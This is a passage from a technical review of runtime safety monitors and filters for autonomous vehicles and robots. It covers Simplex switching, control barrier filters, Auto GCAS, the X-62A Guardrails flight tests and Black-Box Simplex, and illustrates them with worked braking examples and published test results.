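A designer can prevent this by requiring more guaranteed safe time to return control to the planner than to keep the planner in control. If the planner regains control only when the car has 0.4 seconds of guaranteed safety, instead of 0.2, the fallback brakes for 1.1 seconds and slows the car to 4.5 m/s. Control switches less often, but each intervention slows the car more. Desai and colleagues leave the choice of the inner set and of Δ to the programmer.

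They also define a condition that the safety proof does not need. From every safe state, the fallback must eventually bring the system into the inner set and keep it there for at least Δ seconds, so that the planner can regain control. A fallback that only brakes can fail this condition. If the monitor checks every half second, the planner may take control of a stationary car 2.4 metres from the wall. If the planner then accelerates until the next check, the fallback stops the car 1.8 metres from the wall. The planner needs 2.4 metres to regain control, so the car stays there unless the fallback can also reverse.

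Phan and colleagues propose two rules for returning control to the planner in their design. The simpler rule returns control once the system is far enough from the switching boundary. The other simulates the planner for several steps and returns control if the monitor would not have to intervene. This forecast is less reliable with a randomized planner, because the next run may produce a different plan. But a wrong forecast only causes another switch, since the monitor still checks every command.

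### The SOTER drone tests

Desai and colleagues tested their framework on a surveillance drone that patrols a model city. They assumed fixed obstacles known in advance, no wind, and estimates of the drone's state that were accurate within known bounds. They split the software into three parts, each with its own planner, fallback and monitor.

One part protected the route planner, which used RRT* from a widely used open-source library. The researchers inserted bugs so that some routes passed through obstacles, and the monitor was meant to keep colliding waypoints from reaching the rest of the system. This applies an envelope directly to a randomized planner, but the paper gives no separate results for this part.

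A second monitor protects the drone's battery. It takes the current charge and subtracts the most that any command could use in 2Δ seconds. If the remainder would not cover a landing from the drone's maximum height, the fallback lands the drone. The planner regains control only when the battery is above 85%. Because charge changes slowly, this monitor can run less often than the motion monitor.

The third part protected the controller that flies the drone from one waypoint to the next. This was the standard controller of an open-source autopilot, which tended to overshoot at high speed and sometimes hit obstacles. On its own, it completed a tour of four points in 10 seconds on average. The tour took 14 seconds with the monitor and fallback in place, an increase of 40%, and 24 seconds with the fallback alone.

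The longest test ran the complete software in simulation for 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometres. Desai and colleagues count 109 cases in which a fallback took over and avoided a potential failure. The planners were in control more than 96% of the time. There were also 34 crashes, and in each one the monitor had signalled the switch but the computer did not run the fallback in time.

These crashes don't contradict the proof, since its first condition is that the fallback runs at least once every Δ seconds, but they show how much safety depends on meeting that condition. The drone crashed about once every three hours, and the fallback came too late in roughly a quarter of the cases that needed it (or nearly a third, if the 109 include the crashes). Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes, but they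 left that for future work. They don't say how often the drone would have crashed without protection in the same 104 hours, so it is hard to tell how much the envelope reduced the risk.

### Attempts to switch less often

A monitor that checks each command before the vehicle executes it doesn't have to allow for the worst possible command. Phan and colleagues' monitor checks whether the proposed command would, within one time step, take the system out of the region from which the fallback can keep it safe. If a car's planner proposes to hold 10 m/s for the next 0.1 seconds, the car will travel one metre and then need 10 metres to stop. The monitor can therefore accept the command at a gap of 11 metres, instead of the 13.3 metres needed to allow for the worst command. With half-second steps, the figures are 15 and 28.4 metres. The monitor must finish the check before the command is due, and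 a fallback command must be ready to replace a rejected one immediately.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) divides switching rules into three groups: formulas derived in advance, proofs done at run time, and approximations based on fixed sets. The formulas usually predict one control period ahead by estimating how fast a barrier function can change and bounding the error of that estimate. The formula for the car's shrinking margin is a simple example. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives such formulas automatically. In tests on a simulated microgrid (a small local electricity network), the monitor switched only a short time before a violation became unavoidable.

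#### Retraining the planner

Phan and colleagues reduce interventions by retraining the planner. In their Neural Simplex design, the planner is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. When the monitor rejects a command, the system adds that command to the training data with a large penalty. While the fallback is in control, the system simulates the network's commands without executing them, and the network learns from the results.

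They compared this penalty with a more obvious method that replaces each refused command with the fallback's command and trains the network on the replacement. The task was to balance an inverted pendulum. After a million training steps, they tested each network from 1,000 random starting states and stopped a run as soon as the network proposed a command that the monitor would refuse. The networks trained on replacements failed in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. Those trained with the penalty completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Both learning algorithms they tried gave the same result.

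This may be because the training data contained only safe replacements, so the first group never learned what was wrong with their own commands. A planner trained behind a monitor can therefore come to depend on it. But controlling a pendulum is much simpler than driving or flying, and the comparison covered only initial training, so it provides little evidence about how well retraining would work during a real mission.

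#### Learning when to switch

Miller and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to the switching rule itself. The rule earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the planner is in control and a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. They prove that the best rule under these rewards is safe, provided that a safe rule exists and the penalty is at least

r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

Here r_max is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of possible states, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The total discounted reward under any rule is at most r_max/(1 − γ). Dividing by γⁿ makes the penalty outweigh that amount even if the failure happens as late as possible.

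The formula gives impractically large penalties for realistic systems. With their γ of 0.995 and a million states, the penalty would have more than 2,000 digits. They therefore replaced n with the maximum number of steps in a training run. For runs of 400 steps, this gives a penalty of about 1,500, but the argument then covers only failures within 400 steps.

They compared the learned rule with one that computes the planner's reachable set and switches if that set touches the unsafe region. In each scenario, one or more vehicles follow a leader without coming too close. The table gives the share of time the planner was in control, averaged over 100 randomized trials.

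| Scenario | Learned rule | Reachable-set rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another at constant speed | 65% | 20% |
| Vehicle following a leader in circles | 57% | 7% |
| The same with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft following a leader above terrain | 89% | 48% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 47% | 54% |

The learned rule gave the planner more time in three of the five scenarios and less in the other two, both of which involved steering around an obstacle. It also decided faster, which allows a shorter monitoring period. In the aircraft scenario it took less than 4 milliseconds, compared with about 180 for the reachable-set rule.

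Neither rule broke the safety limit in these trials. Only testing supports the learned rule's safety, because the theorem applies to the best possible rule, which training may not find. In one scenario Miller and colleagues needed a network with twice as many units per layer to get a safe rule, and in every scenario they chose the final network from those that had been safe in evaluation. A hundred trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 3%. If the purpose of the monitor is to avoid trusting an unverified neural network, using another one to decide when to switch reintroduces the same problem.

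*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) avoids deep neural networks in the switch for this reason. The vehicle is a six-rotor drone whose fallback cuts the thrust and opens a parachute. The learned switch is a weighted sum of a few quantities, including the drone's velocity, the wind, and the direction and distance to the edge of the permitted area, and an engineer can inspect the weights.

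Opening a parachute cannot be undone, so an unnecessary intervention always ends the flight. This irreversibility also complicates training, which normally requires some random actions. If 1% of steps are random and half of those open the parachute, fewer than one flight in a hundred gets through 1,000 steps, so the system hardly ever learns the value of completing a mission. Lazarus and colleagues therefore had to design a different way of exploring. They report that the learned switch consistently outperformed one designed by hand.

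Their reward is −1 for leaving the permitted area and −α for opening the parachute, so opening it is better only if the chance of leaving the area otherwise is greater than roughly α. With α = 0.1, the parachute would stay closed until that chance reached about 10%. This may be a sensible trade-off for a cheap drone over empty land, but it differs from SOTER's aim of ruling out leaving the safe set altogether.

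#### Enlarging the region at run time

Some nuisance interventions occur because the verified region is smaller than the true safe region. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) starts with a small verified region and enlarges it while the system runs. When the planner proposes a command that would lead outside the region, the system tries to prove that the fallback could keep the vehicle safe from the new states. If the proof succeeds, the system adds those states to the region and allows the command. If the proof fails, the system can search for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the region and add that sequence to the fallback. If the search also fails, the fallback takes over.

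One test of the method used a simulated race car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The fallback controller steered the car to the middle of the track and stopped it. The first lap needed many new proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each, because the car kept returning to states that the system had already verified. Each proof covers a small box of states around the new state. With the smallest boxes tested, the system successfully extended the verified region 2,945 times, and the fallback intervened in 123 of 15,000 control cycles. With boxes four times as wide, there were only 803 extensions but 268 interventions, because a larger box is harder to prove safe.

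Checking a command against the existing region took about 10 milliseconds, but a new proof took up to a second, which is too long for many vehicles to wait. The fallback can take over while the proof runs, and the planner benefits from the result the next time it reaches the same states. Repairing the fallback takes much longer. Ten simulated laps with repairs took 4 hours on the Spielberg track and 18 hours on Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making the repairs in a simulator before deployment.

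The car model was very simple. The car could change speed instantly, so it had no braking distance, which is the main difficulty in the braking example. More realistic models would make each proof harder.

The method also works best when the planner keeps returning to the same states, as a racing car does, but a randomized planner may keep finding new ones. When Maderbacher and colleagues tested a partly random controller on two connected water tanks, the region still stopped growing after a while, which they attribute to the limited range of the random commands. That system has only two water levels to track. A random tree search for a drone with twelve state variables could keep reaching unverified states for much longer.

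A larger region does not prevent rapid switching when the controller keeps pushing the system toward a real limit. In another water-tank test, the controller constantly tried to add water. New proofs soon became unnecessary, but the fallback kept closing the valve to prevent an overflow, so control switched rapidly between the two.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, is the best-known switching monitor in regular service. It compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map and flies a recovery maneuver if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. DefenceTalk quotes a figure of 34 such US Air Force F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

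According to the U.S. Air Force, tests that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the recoveries were independent and typical of real use, this would put the failure rate below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. By 2016 the software was on more than 600 F-16s.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, officially counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014 (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, undated web page). AFRL also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from this kind of accident. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing it on two more types of jet.

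Avoiding nuisance interventions was a central design concern because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. AFRL says the system starts its recovery "at the last instant", which leaves the pilot in control for as long as possible. Pilots can also override it, according to Defence Blog. Neither AFRL nor the Air Force gives a rate of nuisance interventions in these accounts. The system's reliability can't be calculated from the number of saves alone, because the calculation also requires the number of crashes it failed to prevent.

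Auto GCAS supervises human pilots, who are trained to avoid the ground and rarely need the system. SOTER's simulated drone needed its fallback about once an hour. A randomized planner that often proposes commands near the boundary would need a monitor far more often than a pilot does, and in surroundings that may not match a stored map. Auto GCAS's saves are strong evidence that a late automatic switch can work on a fast aircraft, but we cannot use them to predict how often such a switch would fail with a random tree search in control.

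## Can the monitor correct a command instead of replacing it?

A switching monitor can only accept the planner's command or hand control to the fallback, so a car whose planner accelerates slightly too hard may suddenly brake at full force. A safety filter changes the command instead. Hobbs and colleagues require the executed command to keep the system safe and, subject to that, to be as close as possible to the planner's command.

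### The closest safe command

The usual filter solves a small optimization problem at every control step. If u_p is the planner's command, the filter chooses the command u that

minimizes ‖u − u_p‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x),

with u inside the limits of the motors or brakes. The constraint is the control barrier condition, which limits how fast the safety margin h may fall. At any one moment the state x is a known number, so the constraint is linear in u even if the vehicle's dynamics are not. A problem with a squared distance to minimize and linear constraints is called a quadratic program. Standard solvers handle small ones quickly, and this one has at most one best answer.

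For the car driving at a wall, the condition is again

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1),

with b = 5 m/s². The filter leaves the planner's acceleration alone if it is below this limit and otherwise replaces it with the limit. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s, α is 1 per second and the planner wants to accelerate at 3 m/s². With a gap of 30 metres, h is 20 metres and the limit is 5 m/s², so nothing changes. With a gap of 12 metres, h is 2 metres and the limit is −4 m/s², so the car has to brake at 4 m/s² or more.

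The designer chooses α, which determines how early the filter acts. The table shows the effect of α at 10 m/s, again with a planner that commands 3 m/s².

| α (per second) | Gap at which correction begins | Highest acceleration allowed at 12 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 m | −4.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 26 m | −4 m/s² |
| 2 | 18 m | −3 m/s² |
| 5 | 13.2 m | 0 |

A small α starts restricting the planner farther from the wall but makes the ride gentler. If the planner keeps commanding 3 m/s² after the correction begins, braking with α = 1 builds up over about three seconds and peaks near 3.8 m/s². With α = 5, it exceeds 4.9 m/s² within a second. The α = 5 filter starts to act at about the same distance as the SOTER monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds (13.3 metres), but it first reduces the acceleration, whereas SOTER's fallback would brake fully at once.

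The length of the control step limits how large α can be. The monitor enforces the barrier condition only at the instant it calculates a command, and the car keeps that command until the next calculation. With α = 20 and a step of 0.1 seconds, a car with an 11-metre gap could accelerate at 3 m/s². One step later, its gap would be about 0.6 metres shorter than the distance it needs to stop. As a rule, α has to stay below one divided by the step length, which is 10 per second here, and designers usually choose a somewhat lower value.

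The benefit of a small correction is clearer when a robot can move in more than one direction. Suppose a slow robot that can set its velocity directly is 0.2 metres from a wall. With α = 1, it may approach the wall at no more than 0.2 m/s. If the planner commands 0.7 m/s towards the wall and 0.7 m/s along it, the filter reduces the first to 0.2 m/s and keeps the second, so the robot still makes progress along the wall. But if the planner commands motion straight towards an obstacle, there is no sideways motion to keep, and the robot can stop in front of it permanently. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) adds a sideways component to the controller being filtered to avoid this kind of deadlock.

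A correction also makes the rest of the plan out of date. If a tree search plans to pass an obstacle at a certain speed and the filter slows the robot, the later steps of that plan start from a state the robot never reached. The planner has to replan from the actual state, and if it doesn't account for the filter, it may propose the same unsafe motion again.

### When no command satisfies the condition

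The quadratic program has no solution if the brakes or motors are too weak to satisfy the barrier condition, as happens with the rule of staying one second from the wall. Several conditions can also conflict, for example when two robots approach a third from opposite sides and it can't move away from one without moving towards the other.

Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the solver violate the condition at a high penalty. Gadipudi and colleagues need one for robots that control their acceleration, because a robot can coast towards an obstacle in a state where no permitted acceleration satisfies the condition. With slack, the solver still returns a command, but the command may be unsafe. Under the one-second rule, if the car were travelling at 20 m/s and were 20 metres from the wall, a filter with slack would brake as hard as it could, and the car would still hit the wall at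 about 14 m/s. To get the guarantee, a designer must either prove that a solution exists throughout the safe set, as it does for the car's true margin, or keep a fallback ready.

### Searching for a safe continuation

A predictive filter can correct a command without a barrier function. It uses a model of the vehicle to search for a sequence of N commands, u₀ to u_(N−1), that obeys every safety rule along the way and ends in a set of states already known to be safe, such as a standstill. It picks the sequence that minimizes ‖u₀ − u_p‖², so that the first command, u₀, is as close as possible to the planner's command, u_p. The vehicle executes only u₀, and the filter then searches again. Singletary and colleagues list this approach, which they call model predictive control, among the standard ways of building a safety filter.

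If the model is exact, the unused commands in the sequence are still safe at the next step, and the filter can complete the sequence by adding one command that keeps the vehicle in the final safe set. Therefore, if a safe sequence exists at the start, one exists at every step. If the solver fails or runs out of time, the vehicle can follow the sequence stored from the previous step.

With steps of 0.1 seconds, a predictive filter would let the car, travelling at 10 m/s, accelerate at 3 m/s² until the gap fell to about 11.6 metres. At 11.2 metres it would allow about 1 m/s², and at 11 metres the car could only hold its speed. The barrier filter with α = 1 starts intervening at 26 metres. The predictive filter therefore gives the planner much more freedom, but it has to brake almost fully soon after it first intervenes.

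Like the simulated backup maneuver, the search has to cover the whole stop, which here means at least 20 commands, so it takes more computing time than a single correction. Around obstacles, the problem is usually no longer a quadratic program, and the solver can fail to find a safe sequence even when one exists. But the filter can find escapes that a fixed backup maneuver doesn't include, such as a right turn for the aircraft whose only backup was a left turn.

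### Blending the planner with a backup

Singletary and colleagues use a simpler method for their Guardrails system, which mixes the planner's command with that of a backup controller:

u = (1 − λ)u_p + λu_b, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_I)).

Here u_b is the backup command, and h_I is the margin the system finds by simulating the backup maneuver from the current state. Far from the boundary, λ is close to zero and the planner has control. At the boundary, λ is one and the backup has full control, which keeps the system in the safe set if the backup controller alone would do so. The positive constant β sets how quickly the planner regains influence as the margin grows.

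For the car, the backup is full braking at 5 m/s². With β = 0.5 per metre and a gap of 12 metres, λ is about 0.37. If the planner commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the two commands almost cancel and the car coasts. At a gap of 30 metres, λ is below 0.0001, so the planner's command goes through almost unchanged.

This method needs neither an optimization solver nor the computationally demanding gradient of h_I. But λ depends only on the margin, not on whether the planner's command is safe. If the planner is already braking at 4 m/s² with a gap of 12 metres, blending increases the braking to about 4.4 m/s², whereas the quadratic program with α = 1 would not change the command. The blended command may also be worse than either original. If the planner steers left around a pole and the backup steers right, the blend can head towards the pole until the shrinking margin gives the backup enough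 weight.

### The Guardrails flights

The Guardrails tests of September 2024 used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, with a human pilot as the planner. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn, left or right depending on which was shorter. Because the turn was level, the same maneuver could keep the aircraft within both its altitude limits and a geofence (a virtual fence).

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to push the aircraft first through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then through a floor of 18,700 feet, but it stayed within both limits. The pilot always had some control because λ remained below one throughout, and λ fell quickly to zero when the pilot turned away from the ceiling. In the geofence test, the aircraft flew straight at the fence, and Guardrails banked it until it flew parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but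 λ was close to one and the aircraft kept its course.

The hardest tests combined the fence, an altitude floor and a limit on g-force (the load on the aircraft and pilot as a multiple of gravity). In one, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes. In another, the pilot turned hard towards the fence with the nose down, then pulled up sharply at the floor. Guardrails allowed the climb but capped the commanded load at 4 g.

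Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen scenarios as successes, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g in several of them. Guardrails enforced this limit by capping the command, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simple delay in the model. A margin below the limit would have absorbed the error. The model also treated the aircraft as a point mass, ignored wind, and left out airspeed control, although some tests involved rapid losses of speed.

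The altitude test also showed two drawbacks of blending. When the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ rose and fell. The guardrails also became active relatively far from the floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more authority, but they preferred to leave the pilot more control. The bobbing could be harder to reduce with an algorithm in the pilot's place, because a randomized planner may change its command abruptly from one cycle to the next, and the blend passes on a share 1 − λ of every jump. The flights did not test this, because a human pilot gave the commands in all of them.

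### Filtering compared with switching

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) compared switching with closest-command filtering on the same task in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*. In their simulation, a spacecraft approaches another from almost ten kilometres away under a controller that ignores the speed limits. The main limit falls from about 4.3 m/s at one kilometre to 0.2 m/s at contact. They tested each method with a safe region defined in advance and with one found by simulating a backup maneuver. Computing times are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest method.

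| Method | Computing time | Behaviour near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, region defined in advance | 1.00 | Holds the craft at the limit |
| Closest command, region defined in advance | 3.25 | Acts early and never touches the limit |
| Switching, simulated backup | 11.31 | Switches rapidly back and forth |
| Closest command, simulated backup | 13.33 | Looks the same as with a region defined in advance |

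All four methods kept the spacecraft safe. The closest-command filters were smoother than switching but slower. Filtering took more than three times as long as switching when the safe region was defined in advance, but only 18% longer with a simulated backup, because the simulation took up most of the time. A designer who can define the safe region in advance therefore reduces run time more by doing that than by choosing switching over filtering.

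Switching was not always rough. The first method in the table had a special backup that held the craft exactly at the limit. The third method's rapid switching probably came from the contrast between the aggressive planner and a backup controller that steered towards a parking orbit. Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching where computing power is scarce, and closest-command filters for physical tests and operations when the computer is fast enough. The comparison covers one task with six state variables and no disturbances, so the ratios could be quite different for another vehicle.

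A filter also takes longer to compute as the number of things to avoid grows. Twenty robots sharing a space form 190 pairs, and every pair adds a constraint. In simulations by Gadipudi and colleagues, the joint quadratic program for twenty robots took 16.9 milliseconds to solve, about a third of the time available per control step. Solving it also required every robot's position and proposed command, so the robots needed a central computer or constant communication.

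Switching is easier to verify than filtering because the fallback is a known controller that engineers can test on its own, and the monitor only has to choose between two commands. A filter can produce a command that nobody has tried before, and its safety depends on the gradient, the solver and the time the solver takes. Engineers can reduce this dependence by treating the solver as another unverified component. A short trusted program checks the solver's answer against the barrier inequality and uses the fallback if the answer fails or arrives late. As with the fast sorting routine in Sha's example, a mistake by the solver then reduces performance but not safety.

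Filtering and switching can also work in layers. Dunlap and colleagues describe a filter that handles everyday corrections as "Plan B". If the filter isn't sufficient or a fault undermines it, Plan C puts the backup controller in charge until a specified condition is met. Plan D is a last resort to prevent the loss of the spacecraft, such as a mode in which the spacecraft points its solar panels at the Sun and waits.

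### Filters on vision-language-action policies

Vision-language-action policies are large neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. Filters suit them because developers can't prove much about their output and retraining them is expensive. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) put a barrier-function filter on one such policy, π0.5. The filter builds its safety function from perception data while the robot moves, and protects the whole arm and any object in the gripper. They tested it on SafeLIBERO, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as an existing set of manipulation tasks with obstacles added.

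With the filter, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%. The robot also completed more tasks, perhaps because a collision often spoils the task. A filter could avoid every collision by never letting the arm move, so *Your Model Already Knows* uses the share of episodes that are both successful and collision-free as its main measure. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real arm among moving obstacles and people.

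Collisions still occurred in about one simulated episode in eleven. The barrier condition would prevent them if the safety function and the robot model were exact, so some assumption failed in those episodes. Perception errors are a likely cause, because an obstacle missing from the safety function adds no constraint to the quadratic program.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) removes much of this uncertainty by giving a lookahead filter an exact simulator. The filter increased the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. For π0.5 on one benchmark, the share rose from 65.7% to 91.4%. Of 210 episodes run both with and without the filter, 55 became safe with it and one became unsafe, while the success rate fell by about three points. The largest gain, 30.8 points, is less reliable because most of it came from a single task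 the researchers chose after an exploratory run. No real robot has an exact simulator of its surroundings, but the results suggest that even with perfect prediction, some episodes remain unsafe if the filter can't find a good alternative.

### Training behind a filter

Developers also use filters during training to keep a policy from damaging the robot while it learns by trial and error. The policy may come to rely on the filter. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. They repeated each set-up with ten random seeds, then tested every policy with the monitor on and off.

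Policies depended on the monitor most clearly in a two-dimensional docking task with a switching monitor that simulated a backup. They docked successfully in 92% of runs with the monitor and 34% without it. Not every policy became dependent, and Hamilton and colleagues attribute the difference between policies to the random seed. Penalizing the policy slightly for each intervention made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. Penalized policies succeeded at the same task in 73% of runs with the monitor and 46% without it.

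They recommend training with a switching monitor whose safe region is defined in advance, because policies trained that way consistently performed well once the monitor was removed. The results support this more for task success than for safety. In the docking task, policies trained with such a monitor but no penalty still docked in 83% of runs after its removal, but they broke a speed limit about 155 times per run, in runs that averaged 230 steps. With the penalty, they docked in 89% of runs and broke a limit about once per run. Policies trained with penalties for breaking the limits but no monitor also broke about one per run. Most of the safe behaviour therefore came from the penalty, and the monitor mainly kept the training itself safe.

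Gadipudi and colleagues report a more extreme result for soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm. Policies trained behind a filter collided in 98% of episodes when the filter was removed. They attribute this to action aliasing, in which the filter turns many different proposals into the same action. For the car with a 12-metre gap and α = 1, the filter replaces proposals to accelerate at 3 m/s², hold the speed or brake at 3 m/s² with braking at 4 m/s². The result is the same each time, so the policy can't learn that the first proposal is much worse than the third.

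Training the policy on the executed command instead of the proposal failed to fix this on Phan and colleagues' pendulum, and it often failed for Hamilton and colleagues too. With one of the two learning algorithms Hamilton and colleagues used, a policy trained on corrected commands lasted only 65 of 200 steps on the pendulum without the monitor, although the other algorithm didn't have this problem. Gadipudi and colleagues think part of the problem is that a filter that works well keeps the robot away from near-collisions, so the policy has no data from which to learn how to handle them.

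The method therefore combines two kinds of training. The policy learns the task from executed commands, using an algorithm designed for stored data. The software also generates states in which robots are about to collide, computes the filter's response to each, and trains the policy to copy it, so no robot has to enter these states. Each robot then acts on what it senses nearby, without a filter. These policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to about 0.17%. Policies that could observe the whole scene had collisions in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

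Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small errors don't accumulate. For robots that set their velocity directly, if the policy never violates the barrier condition by more than ν, the margin h never falls below −ν/α. If a robot approaches an obstacle at most 0.05 m/s too fast and α is 1 per second, it can go at most 5 centimetres past its safety margin, so a 5-centimetre buffer prevents a collision. However, training only makes the error small on average over the invented states. To bound the probability of a collision from that average, they have to assume that those states cover the ones the robots later encounter.

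Keeping the filter avoids this assumption. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can perform as well as one trained with the safety rules in mind. The result applies to the limit of long training and to a filter that never lets the system leave the safe set. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the same filter in both phases, so that the policy learns to avoid needless corrections. Its filter is a learned approximation, which weakens the guarantee.

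A policy's dependence on the filter does no harm while the filter works, but it removes a second layer of protection. If a sensor fault disables the filter, a policy that has learned to avoid collisions may keep the robot safe until it stops, whereas one that collides in 98% of unfiltered episodes probably won't. Testing the policy in simulation with the filter off shows whether it has learned to avoid collisions.

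## How can a whole plan be checked before it is executed?

A random tree search produces a whole trajectory, often several seconds long, so the monitor can check all of it before the vehicle starts to follow it. Like a short simulation, a check only for collisions along the trajectory can miss a later crash, because the vehicle may reach the end too fast to stop in time.

The monitor therefore needs a stricter rule. A new plan may start only if it ends in a maneuver that is safe forever, such as a stop or an endless circle, or if the vehicle can still switch to such a maneuver partway through. If the braking car is 25 metres from a wall and the plan is to hold 10 m/s for one second and then brake fully, the car will stop 5 metres from the wall, so the plan passes.

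An early version of this rule appears in *Real-Time Motion Planning for Agile Autonomous Vehicles* (Frazzoli, Dahleh and Feron, 2002), which presents a randomized tree planner for vehicles with real dynamics and tests it in simulations of a ground robot and a small helicopter. To keep the vehicle safe even when the onboard computer has little time to plan, the planner guarantees a buffer time before any collision at each milestone, a point that connects branches of the tree. Where possible, the planner can extend this buffer to infinity, which in principle makes the guarantee permanent.

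A plan that is safe for only a finite time can leave the planner less time than that to find a better one. If the car is 30 metres from the wall and holds 10 m/s, it has three seconds before a collision, but it must start braking after two. Safety then depends on the planner finding a better plan within those two seconds, and the theorems about random search give no useful bound on how long that will take. With a maneuver that is safe forever, the vehicle can wait as long as the search takes.

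### Black-Box Simplex

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the usual Simplex requirement that engineers verify the fallback controller in advance, so both the planner and the fallback controller may be unverified. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, physical machines controlled by software.) The monitor checks each sequence of commands that the fallback controller proposes and stores the last sequence that passed.

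A sequence is permanently safe from a given state if the vehicle breaks no safety rule while executing it, or while repeating its last command forever afterwards. This must hold for every disturbance within the assumed limits. The last command must therefore be safe to repeat, such as holding the brakes at a standstill. The system needs one permanently safe sequence to start with, which for a parked car is simply to stay parked. Each time step then has five parts:

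1. The planner proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller builds a sequence that begins with this command and continues with a way to safety.
3. The monitor checks whether the sequence is permanently safe from the current state. If it is, the monitor stores it in place of the old one. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the old sequence stays in place.
4. The monitor sends the first command of the stored sequence to the vehicle and deletes it from the store. If only one command is left, the monitor sends it but also keeps it.
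5. The vehicle moves, and the next step begins.

The safety theorem states that the vehicle never breaks a rule if the first stored sequence is permanently safe and the monitor accepts only permanently safe sequences. The proof shows by induction that the stored sequence is permanently safe from the vehicle's current state at the start of every step.

This is true at the first step by assumption. If it is true at a given step, the stored sequence is permanently safe whether the monitor keeps it or replaces it with one it has just found to be permanently safe. The sequence's first command takes the vehicle to a state that breaks no rule, and the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from that state because the check covered every allowed disturbance. The statement is therefore true at the next step, and so at every step.

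The proof assumes nothing about the planner or the fallback controller, so both can be random or wrong. The monitor also checks a known sequence of commands, so unlike SOTER's switching rule, it doesn't have to allow for the worst possible command. But it does more work at run time. Its model of the vehicle and its test for "safe forever" must both be right.

A monitor that rejected every proposal would satisfy the safety theorem, but the car would never leave its parking space. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a separate transparency theorem, which gives three conditions under which the planner's command goes through at every step:

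- After each command the planner proposes, a permanently safe sequence still exists.
- The fallback controller always finds a permanently safe sequence that begins with the planner's command, if there is one.
- The monitor accepts every permanently safe sequence.

The last two conditions describe ideal components. A real optimizer sometimes misses a safe sequence, and a monitor that overestimates where the vehicle could go rejects some safe sequences. These errors slow the vehicle down but don't affect the safety theorem.

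### When a random tree search finishes late

Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 40 metres away. Its stored plan is to hold this speed for one second and then brake, which would stop it after 20 metres. During that second, an RRT search looks for a new plan that starts from the state the car will be in when the second ends. It finds one that holds 10 m/s for another second before braking, which would stop the car after 30 metres in total.

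If the search and the check finish within the second, the monitor stores the new plan and the car continues without braking. If the search takes 1.3 seconds, the car has already started to brake. It has travelled 12.8 metres and slowed to 8.5 m/s. The monitor rejects the new plan because it starts with the car at the 10-metre point, moving at 10 m/s.

The next search has to start from a point on the braking path. Two seconds after the start, for example, the car will be at 17.5 metres and moving at 5 m/s. If that search succeeds in time, the car can speed up again. If every search fails, the car stops after 20 metres, halfway to the obstacle.

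The late plan slows the car but doesn't make it unsafe, and a planner stuck in an infinite loop would have the same effect. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, extend the design to groups of vehicles. They suggest isolating the monitor from the unverified controllers by running it on separate hardware. They warn that the design is a poor fit for systems in which the monitor often runs out of time. The planner can propose another plan after every rejection, which becomes a problem once the check can make mistakes.

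### Robots and aircraft crossing a circle

Sheikhi and colleagues first tested the design on simulated robots that start on the edge of a circle and must all cross to the opposite side. The planner and the fallback controller both use numerical optimization. The planner pulls the robots towards their targets, and the fallback pushes them out of the circle. The researchers limited the number of optimization steps to make both controllers unreliable.

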